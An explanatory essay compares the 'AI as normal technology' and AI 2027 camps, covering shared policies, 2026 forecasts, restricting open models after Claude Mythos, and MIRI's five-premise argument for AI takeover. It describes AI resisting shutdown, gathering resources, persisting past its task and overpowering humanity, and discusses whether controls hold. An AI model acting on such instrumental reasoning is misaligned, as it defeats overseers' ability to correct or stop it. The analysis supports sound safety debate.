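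Toner and colleagues still want better evidence. One of their suggestions is to watch how quickly AI moves from writing software to running experiments, then proposing them, and finally directing research programmes. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for proposing experiments or directing research.

These disagreements are about bottlenecks and how capable AI will become. Several participants also raised the danger of AI pursuing its own goals, which the workshop report treats as more speculative. But the workshop was about automating research, so AI's goals were unlikely to dominate the discussion.

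### Agreement about strong AGI and alignment

In the joint statement, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, although the *AI 2027* authors think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. Both also agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

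The joint statement describes how each side's views would change if it changed its forecast of what AI will be able to do and when. If Narayanan and Kapoor came to expect strong AGI by 2035, they would have to abandon the framework behind their policies. If Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen came to think strong AGI was a century away, they would expect AI to remain a normal technology for most of that time.

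However, their definition of strong AGI includes both great ability and the capacity to act alone, so it is unclear from their agreement which matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor also take the unusual view that strong AGI is a property of a system together with its environment. They think developers could build it only through long feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. A model that matched top people on every laboratory test might therefore not count as strong AGI. They think their framework could remain useful if strong AGI arrived gradually. They don't say which policies they would support if it arrived quickly, and giving up their framework wouldn't commit them to a halt.

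All five agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They want more alignment research, including on monitoring a model's reasoning and understanding its internal workings. They also agree that alignment shouldn't be the last line of defence, and that developers need controls that work without it.

The two sides disagree about how long those controls would keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor think the controls will help people manage AI as it spreads. According to Asterisk, the other three agree about weaker systems but expect controls to fail as AI becomes "increasingly superhuman", so they consider alignment extremely important for strong AGI.

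Both sides in that disagreement accept that an AI could be misaligned, but they differ over whether people could still contain it. This is the best evidence in the joint statement that they disagree more about AI's capabilities than about its goals. It isn't conclusive, because someone who thinks a seriously hostile AI is very unlikely could still sensibly treat every system as possibly misaligned, as a precaution.

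### The policies they share

All five signatories support these policies:

- Governments should require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and developers should explain in detail why they think their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and independent safety researchers should have legal safe harbours.
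- Governments should build the expertise to follow AI, help evaluate models, and coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which a company's AI improves very rapidly without outsiders knowing.

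They also agree that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can learn to use it against threats such as cyberattacks.

The agreement about critical systems covers only current AI. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* side, though more afraid of AI, adds that it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI in the future, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep deciding how to use AI.

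The joint statement includes neither nonproliferation nor a halt to AI development. Its five writers take no position on open-weight models, chip exports, licences or a cap on capability. Most of the measures they support would produce information or expertise, and none would stop a company from building a more capable model.

The two sides expect very different things from AI self-improvement, but they agree that an intelligence explosion should not be kept secret. If an auditor discovered that a company's AI was rapidly improving itself, the signatories would want the public to find out quickly. They don't say what the government should do next.

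The superintelligence side has since tried to answer that question. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026, then released tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, titled "How to pace the US frontier". According to the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, which goes well beyond watching for it.

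The shared policies still leave room for disagreement. Participants in the CSET workshop generally wanted more transparency but disagreed about how much of it should be compulsory. Strict disclosure laws could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. Toner and colleagues point out that early transparency rules in California and the European Union did little to reveal how far companies had automated their own research.

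### How the forecasts have fared

Several of the shared forecasts already look too cautious. The forecast that AI would be unable to work alone for long was in doubt by May 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan commented on Google's agents. The signatories also expected partial automation to speed up AI research, though not dramatically. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast if a doubling counts as dramatic.

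When Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, signed the statement, their median estimates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, two to four years later than in April 2025. All five signatories thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though these three agreed "only barely".

Signatories from both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within months, results in mathematics gave reason to doubt this forecast. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level problems, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying levels of autonomy, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

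That summer, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it unexpectedly improved a longstanding result on a related problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. It also reports that after an earlier run failed, employees had told Claude to "believe in yourself".

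Much larger results followed in the autumn. On October 6, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

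Whether the forecast has failed depends on what "independently" means. Alpöge says in a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that he set the direction by combining two ideas from a much simpler problem and guided Claude to the right comparable case, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". So a person chose the problem and the opening approach. The summer result was smaller but closer to independent work, since people supplied little more than the challenge and some encouragement.

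If an AI also has to choose its own question, the forecast may still stand, but many doctoral students wouldn't meet that standard either. On a more ordinary reading, the forecast has failed for mathematics, more than two years before the period it covers ends. Forecasters on Metaculus also expected slower progress. Just before the announcement, they predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, although Mowshowitz notes that some hadn't updated their forecasts recently.

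Kapoor and Narayanan had suggested a possible answer ten days before the Riemann proof. With Rishi Bommasani, they described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. A proof in Lean is about as verifiable as a result can be. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

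Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI drew the opposite lesson in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The two sides at the CSET workshop split in much the same way, with one seeing the start of an acceleration and the other seeing a set of tasks that were unusually easy to check.

Here, though, the two readings lead to different expectations. If Yudkowsky is right, AI agents should soon make much more progress on AI research, and some of their papers may start to pass review. If the chasm is real, reviewers should keep rejecting the agents' papers even as the proofs get more impressive. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. The tests look like a good candidate for the metrics that the signatories promised to develop for telling the two futures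 apart.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that it was lucky for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it could act autonomously across the real world. The signatories had expected AI to be uneven in roughly this way. They thought AI might match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. But they wrongly grouped scientific discovery with the tasks that would be hard for AI.

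## Restricting access to AI or preparing society for misuse

The joint statement in Asterisk left out one of the two camps' biggest policy differences, which is who should have access to powerful AI. Much of that dispute is about misuse. A government that fears an AI-assisted attack on its power grid can try to keep capable AI away from attackers, or make the grid harder to attack and quicker to repair.

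### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is too late to keep the knowledge needed to build AI secret. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that many organisations publish their complete code, data and training methods, and that governments and rich companies can easily afford to train a leading model. Keeping AI from all of them would take more international cooperation than governments have ever managed. This is a good argument against trying to keep AI from a country like China, but a weaker one against trying to keep it from a terrorist group, which might understand the methods and still be unable to pay for the training.

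Falling costs weaken that objection. Better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price of any given ability, and a group that can download a model doesn't have to train one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared the prices of two models on security tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost 28 cents.

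Kapoor and Narayanan also think AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The lack of an equivalent for AI is the premise their opponents have most reason to dispute, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can produce.

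If no bottleneck lasts, enforcement has to keep getting stricter. As training got cheaper, inspectors who began with a few enormous data centres would have to watch many smaller ones. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that governments would then have to restrict open-weight models and even online access to companies' own models. They object to this on grounds of liberty as well as cost.

Their last argument would apply even if a ban worked. If a few companies supplied nearly all AI, one flaw in a popular model would affect every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers that ran Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. And if someone leaked a model's weights, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences.

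Narayanan and Kapoor extend this criticism to how companies design AI. For example, a company might give a chatbot access to people's search histories so it can judge whether a request is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures could give AI more access, resources and autonomy, making it more powerful in the way people worried about superintelligence want to avoid.

### The case for restricting access

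In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can count them. Sellers would need a licence that named the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer said. Chips could also verify their own location and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad.

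They would also protect model weights from theft and have AI companies check who their customers are. They want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. But they don't support every restriction that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about. They doubt that traditional licensing suits AI developers, because good safety practice changes every year, and suggest making developers partly liable for serious misuse instead. They also think it is implausible that weights can be protected from the most capable states, so they aim to prevent theft by terrorists and disloyal employees.

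Their strategy covers several dangers, and only some of them depend on AI having goals.

| Danger | Whose goals cause it? | Main response in *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists make a pathogen or attack infrastructure | The terrorists' | Nonproliferation |
| A state uses AI to seek dominance | The state's | Deterrence through threats of sabotage |
| Someone releases an agent told to "survive and spread" | A person's at first, then the agent's | Nonproliferation and safeguards |
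| People come to depend on AI until they can't switch it off | Nobody has to intend it | Keeping people in charge of key decisions |
| Automated AI research outruns its safeguards | Possibly the AI's own | Deterrence, monitoring and containment |

Terrorism is the main reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for nonproliferation. They expect fear of retaliation to restrain large states, but think terrorists are too unpredictable to be deterred this way, so governments must limit what terrorists can do. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar group could do far more harm with an AI that explained how to make and spread a lethal pathogen.

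That argument doesn't require the AI to have goals of its own, since an AI that did exactly what the cult asked would be just as worrying. Later in the strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues say that models acquire values nobody programmed and that developers need to correct them. Someone could reject that claim and still accept the case for keeping chips away from terrorists.

### What resilience would involve

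Before the normal-technology essay, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) called preparing society for AI a crucial complement to changing what AI systems can do. Narayanan and Kapoor go further by putting resilience first, and they sort resilience policies into four categories.

| Category | Examples from the essay | Could it backfire with superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | No |
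| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, technical experts in government, public understanding of AI | No |
| Preparing specific defences | Early warnings, incident reports, incentives for defenders to use AI | No |
| Spreading AI and the power to regulate it | Open model releases, AI widely available for defence, several competing regulators | Yes, by the authors' own account |

The categories help in different ways in a crisis. If criminals used AI to break into hospital computers, an early-warning system could alert other hospitals within hours, and incident reports would help investigators learn how the attack worked. If the government had hired people who understood AI, it could send useful advice. An open-weight model would let a small hospital's security team look for the same flaw without sending private data to an AI company.

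Criminals could use an open model too, and nobody could recall it. Anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards. If open models ever became capable of escaping people's control, stopping them would require finding every copy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend being ready to change course, but that would help little here because an open release is one of the few policies in their programme that a government can't reverse.

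### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to decide who should have access. They argue that everyone should have a technology that helps defenders more, and that governments should limit access to one that helps attackers more and could cause catastrophic harm. If it helps attackers but the harm stays local, they consider it debatable whether to limit access.

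Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that rule. They think tools for finding software flaws have usually favored defenders, and they say that restricting these tools would be counterproductive unless that changed. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, have been finding flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, and they have become standard defensive tools. Defenders can run them on their own systems first and have better access to those systems than an intruder does.

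Hendrycks and colleagues reply that flaws must be fixed as well as found. Power grids and water systems can go years without a fix because operators can't shut them down, or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They accept that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are in a better position. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. The two sides agree more about which systems are vulnerable than about what to do until they are fixed.

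The two sides disagree more sharply about biology. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage, since a pathogen copies itself and a cure can take years to develop. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a chatbot can supply. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also hinder attackers who had never used AI. This is a sensible policy, but it has to work nearly every time, because one successful attack could be catastrophic.

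### Making use of the delay

Helen Toner, who later led the report on CSET's workshop, takes a position between the two in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could soon help people carry out attacks that kill thousands or millions, that some will try, and that society isn't ready. But she thinks strict, indefinite nonproliferation would be a mistake.

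Toner's main reason is a distinction between the most advanced AI at any moment and a fixed level of ability. The best model keeps getting more expensive to train, so governments can keep track of the few organisations able to build it, but matching last year's best model keeps getting cheaper. A terrorist who wants to make smallpox needs only AI that is good enough for the task, and that standard doesn't rise. Chip controls could therefore limit how many companies compete at the frontier, but Toner considers them useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement.

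This largely settles the argument over whether AI chips are comparable to uranium. As Hendrycks and colleagues say, access to chips limits who can build the most advanced AI. But restricting chips does not reliably keep any particular dangerous ability out of reach, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, and terrorist misuse depends on particular abilities.

Toner calls the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to build defences. She supports modest delays, such as keeping new models private for a while, and better tests to show what is coming. Both delay and faster preparation reduce the time that people are exposed. Suppose criminals get a new hacking ability six months after the leading laboratories, and hospitals need 24 months to prepare. The hospitals will be vulnerable for 18 months. Doubling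 the delay would cut the vulnerable period to 12 months, halving the preparation time would cut it to six, and doing both would eliminate it. A company that can fix its software in a month would need no extra delay.

Whether to restrict access to AI or prepare society for misuse depends on how long a restriction can hold and how quickly defenders can act. Neither depends on an AI's goals. The offence-defence balance affects how much defenders have to do. If no defence is possible, the restriction would have to last forever, which is why the disagreement about biology is so hard to resolve.

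Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely. This is a little unfair, because they write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" to misuse and gives governments time to build resilience. But their proposed ban on open-weight models with expert-level virology skills has no end date, and they devote far more of their plan to restrictions than to how governments should use that time.

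People can also prefer resilience without thinking AI is normal. One critic who rejects most of Narayanan and Kapoor's view says their policy conclusions may still be right, precisely because AI isn't normal. If AI will make attackers much more capable, slowing down defenders could be disastrous. The critic's most concrete fear is engineered pathogens, which people could make with AI's help even if the AI never acted on its own.

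### The test case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. It didn't release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the announcement warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". Anthropic was therefore trying to create something like Toner's buffer, and didn't claim it could keep the ability secret for good.

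The buffer still existed in the summer, when AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, before Mythos. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* was therefore premature in arguing in June that freely available models had made restricting Mythos pointless. Open-weight models were catching up, since AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, but it warned that they might not match the latest jump as quickly.

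By October, open-weight models had come close to Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, whose cybersecurity index gives the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Mythos Preview at 165 and the best closed models at 171, but warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap grew or shrank over the summer.

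A gap of six or seven months is a little longer than the "few months" Kapoor and Narayanan estimated, but their estimate looks right for AI abilities in general. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Either way, the delay is much shorter than the time many hospitals and power companies would need to replace old systems.

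### The attacks that followed

In late September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Around that time, Nathan Lambert, who favors open models, wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start. He noted that GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been available for over a month without much public sign of harm.

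A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert mostly stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors, which it said began in September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The quiet in early autumn was therefore weak evidence that open models were harmless, because attacks were already increasing before officials reported it.

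*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC blamed the lower cost of attacks on widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide access to AI models, so a ban on open-weight releases would have left attackers with another source. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Organisations that neglected basic security had lost much of their margin for error.

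How much harm this has done is still unclear. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that some security firms no longer have the capacity to help everyone who asks, though others don't see the same problem.

Defenders have been repairing flaws quickly. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes an early November speech by Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC. The project behind the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, and Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. But he warned that Britain could still face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a much larger scale.

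A software fix can help attackers before it protects anyone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack six versions of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Browsers are among the most frequently updated programs, so this is worrying evidence about software that updates more slowly.

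### What each camp can claim

Kapoor and Narayanan can say that restricting Mythos gained only about half a year, as they would have expected. In their May essay, they called Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". The attackers used old weaknesses that ordinary security measures still protect against. The leading open-weight models came from Chinese companies, so an American ban on releasing such models wouldn't have stopped them.

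Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI tends to favor defenders looked weaker in the autumn. An NCSC official argued in September that attackers could use AI more freely, and events since then have mostly supported his view. A criminal loses little if an automated attack fails, while a hospital can lose a vital system if an automated repair goes wrong. Defenders may still gain the advantage once they have fixed the backlog of vulnerabilities, as they did with fuzzers, but Kapoor and Narayanan said the transition wouldn't be smooth.

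Supporters of nonproliferation can argue that the delay was valuable because the organisations in Glasswing could start fixing their software months before a comparable open-weight model existed. They can also cite the Firefox test as support for what Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about slow repairs. But nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, so it is hard to tell how much harm the delay prevented. The episode also provides little evidence about bioweapons, where the argument for restricting access is strongest.

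Another delay before open-weight models catch up may already have begun. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC described a further jump in AI's hacking ability on December 1, after two models completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, in which the testers had planted no flaw. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind, they will be able to do the same by mid-2027. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, which many have never managed.

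### When misuse isn't the main worry

Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument. People have often adapted when criminals gained new tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work. She is more open to chip controls and international checks when they are meant to manage the most advanced AI.

She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation worry about takeover at least as much as misuse, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. When she questions them, they often turn out to want a delay of a year or two, since they expect AI to advance so quickly that a longer one wouldn't matter. Her impression comes from conversations, and it doesn't fit Hendrycks and colleagues, who discuss both dangers openly. But where Toner is right, better cybersecurity and DNA screening wouldn't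 change the advocates' minds, because they would still worry about takeover.

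## Whether the case for halting superintelligence depends on AI wanting things

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known argument that a superintelligence would take over. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the danger would come from the AI itself, regardless of who built it or what they meant it to do. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* makes much the same case and reports that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

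### The argument in five steps

The book, its online supplement and MIRI's essays cover a lot of ground, but the core of the argument is five premises:

1. Training an AI to do hard tasks produces a system that steers towards outcomes.
2. Developers can't choose those outcomes precisely with current methods.
3. Almost any outcome is easier to achieve for an AI that has more resources and that nobody can switch off.
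4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. There is no second try, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

If one company accepted this argument and stopped work, it would achieve little because its competitors would continue. MIRI therefore wants a worldwide ban. The argument also assumes that AI can become far more capable than people, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

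To see how much each premise matters, we can remove it and keep the other four.

| If this were false | The remaining danger would be |
|---|---|
| Hard tasks produce AI that steers towards outcomes | A powerful tool in the wrong hands |
| Developers can't choose the outcomes | An AI that does exactly what its owners want, which may be bad for everyone else |
| Most outcomes favor gaining resources and avoiding shutdown | An AI with odd aims that mostly leaves people alone |
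| A superintelligence would win | A hostile AI that people can contain |
| There is no second try | Failures that people survive and learn from, though some could be terrible |

The prediction that everyone would die depends on all five. Some of the remaining dangers are still serious enough to justify strict regulation, but they call for different policies. MIRI compares superintelligence to "a sort of global suicide bomb" that kills its own developer. On that view, no country gains by building it first. But if developers could choose an AI's goals, the first country to build a superintelligence might gain enormous power, and governments would have a reason to race.

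### What Yudkowsky and Soares mean by "want"

The supplement's *Resources for Chapter 3* defines an AI as wanting something if it "will behave as though it wants things", meaning that it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change. It may or may not have feelings about any of this. "The Problem" uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. Nothing its opponent does will make Stockfish play less hard to win, but it will change its plan immediately if the opponent blocks that plan.

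Wanting in this sense is a matter of degree. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, starts with a thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F. If its thermometer gets stuck at 67°F, it will run the heater forever, because it can't detect that its method has stopped working. Some animals are only a little more flexible. In 1915, the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a wasp that left a cricket outside its burrow while it went in to check for problems. Fabre moved the cricket a few inches forty times, and each time the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again. A wasp from another colony stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. The second wasp behaved more as though it wanted the cricket in the burrow.

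The argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's AIs are probably not conscious and that a superintelligence wouldn't need to be, but they write in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* that this guess "is not important to our argument". A proof that machines can't feel anything would not refute any of the five premises. This is easy to miss because they often describe what an AI "cares about" or "would like".

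### Does wanting come with competence?

MIRI expects capable AI to pursue goals because long, difficult projects keep going wrong in ways nobody planned for. A driver who has only memorised a list of turns needs a map to find another way when a road closes. Similarly, an AI that can finish a large project needs the skill to find alternatives and a strong tendency to keep looking for them. "The Problem" even says that solving problems over long time horizons is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour.

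If that is right, nobody can consistently expect AI to do everything people can do and yet have no goals. Someone who thinks AI will never pursue goals must also think it will never manage long projects by itself, which is a prediction about capability. In the earlier example with invented numbers, g was the chance of conflicting goals and c the chance that such an AI could overpower people. On MIRI's premise, a sceptic could not raise c a long way while keeping g near zero on the grounds that AI is just a tool.

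Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some hard problems might be solved without a goal-directed AI. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they say an AI with good intuitions about drugs might cure Alzheimer's disease without being strategic or persistent. They think curing cancer is more likely to require a goal-directed system, and that curing ageing almost certainly would.

The best objection is that people could get the same results from many limited systems. Slate Star Codex, a blog, described this idea in *Book Review* (2019), about the engineer Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Humans evolved to run, lift and fight with one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines. AI could develop the same way, with one service designing rockets, another running election campaigns, and no single system having drives of its own.

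The review pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were two different AIs. That evidence is out of date, since a single model can now translate, write software, prove theorems and break into computers. Drexler's idea fits somewhat better with how companies run these models. When Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026, it divided the problem among about 60 subagents, each of which could do a small job and stop. But something still had to keep the whole project going. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about science, crediting the big advances to tenacious people and institutions. An institution can be persistent even if none of its employees cares much about its mission.

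People could keep pursuing a goal themselves and use AI only to answer questions, and the premise doesn't rule this out. But this would be slower, and AI companies are deliberately building systems that work without anyone supervising each step. So even if AI can be competent without pursuing goals, the companies are likely to build systems that are competent and pursue goals.

The security incidents of 2026 support part of the premise. Claude models kept pursuing an assigned task well after they should have stopped, and Anthropic said it found no goals beyond that task. MIRI expects this persistence, but it isn't a lasting aim of the AI's own. The post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that an AI good at long tasks will behave as though it wants things and, separately, that what it wants needn't be what its developers trained it to achieve. The author admits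 to giving "even less argument" for the second claim.

A dispute about whether AI will pursue goals at all may therefore be mostly about capability. Knowing that an AI is capable isn't enough to tell whether its goals will conflict with ours.

### Goals that nobody chose

MIRI says developers grow AIs more than they design them. Training rewards a system for good results, and nobody fully understands the machinery that produces those results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favored humans who had more surviving offspring, but it gave them a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which had helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. When people became clever enough, they invented sweets and birth control, which let them satisfy those desires without having more surviving offspring.

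"The Problem" distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting any particular goal into the system at all. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more basic problem, so the familiar story of a machine that grants a foolish wish too literally is almost optimistic, because it assumes that developers can give the machine the goal they choose.

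Critics say that this is mostly analogy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers little evidence. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open how hard alignment is. Current models follow instructions most of the time, which is at least some evidence that training can instil roughly the intended behaviour.

MIRI replies that behaviour is a poor guide to goals. Training a tiger not to eat people doesn't make it care about them, and the training may fail if the tiger gets hungry. The reply is reasonable, but if bad behaviour supports the premise and good behaviour doesn't count against it, no experiment on today's models could do much to refute the premise, which is roughly the critics' complaint.

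Another objection is that an AI doesn't need exactly the right goals to be safe. Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among the main critiques. An AI could have very strange tastes and still refuse to seize power when it had the chance. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that strange goals lead to catastrophe works only if those goals override that refusal.

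### Why almost any goal might lead to conflict

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such AIs to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all need to stop for fuel. An AI is more likely to achieve its goal if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, controls more resources and has no rivals. It could pursue these conditions without an instinct for self-preservation or any dislike of people. "The Problem" compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without thinking about it.

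The obvious weakness is that what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the goals an AI will actually have. Most ways of arranging a pile of bricks would make a heap, but builders regularly make houses. If training can steer an AI into the small set of goals compatible with human life, it doesn't matter how many other goals are possible. This premise depends heavily on the previous one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence that cares about people is possible, and they say the word "almost" is important in their claim about almost any goal.

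An AI might also have modest goals that a few resources would satisfy. The reply is that an AI would probably have many preferences, and only some would have to be open-ended, meaning that more resources would always help satisfy them, for the concern to hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has 100 unrelated preferences and each has a 2% chance of being open-ended. The chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

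One could use the same arithmetic to argue that at least one of an AI's preferences would protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that having today's humans live freely would not be the best way to satisfy any of an AI's strange preferences. An AI that liked friendly conversation, for example, might prefer talking to something it built for the purpose, much as people who liked fruit came to prefer sweets. That could happen, but the argument doesn't show how likely it is.

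Trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side can't do better by taking what the weaker side has. Some people hope a superintelligence would keep humans around as trading partners, since in economics even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading, but MIRI points out that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

### Winning the conflict at the first attempt

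MIRI asks readers to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do almost 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that they couldn't invent things 10,000 times as fast, just as a car 100 times faster wouldn't make grocery shopping 100 times faster. But it expects them to rely on simulations, plan experiments carefully and use tiny machines or engineered microbes that work much faster than human-sized equipment.

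Lawfare's review treats the outcome of such a conflict as another open question, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say it depends on how much power people have given the AI. MIRI replies that a superintelligence buried deep underground with no network connection might be harmless, but it would also be useless. Companies build AI to change the world, MIRI argues, so they will give it access to the world. This argument is probably stronger than the one about speed. It is also an argument about what people will choose to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think markets, regulators and ordinary caution can influence those choices.

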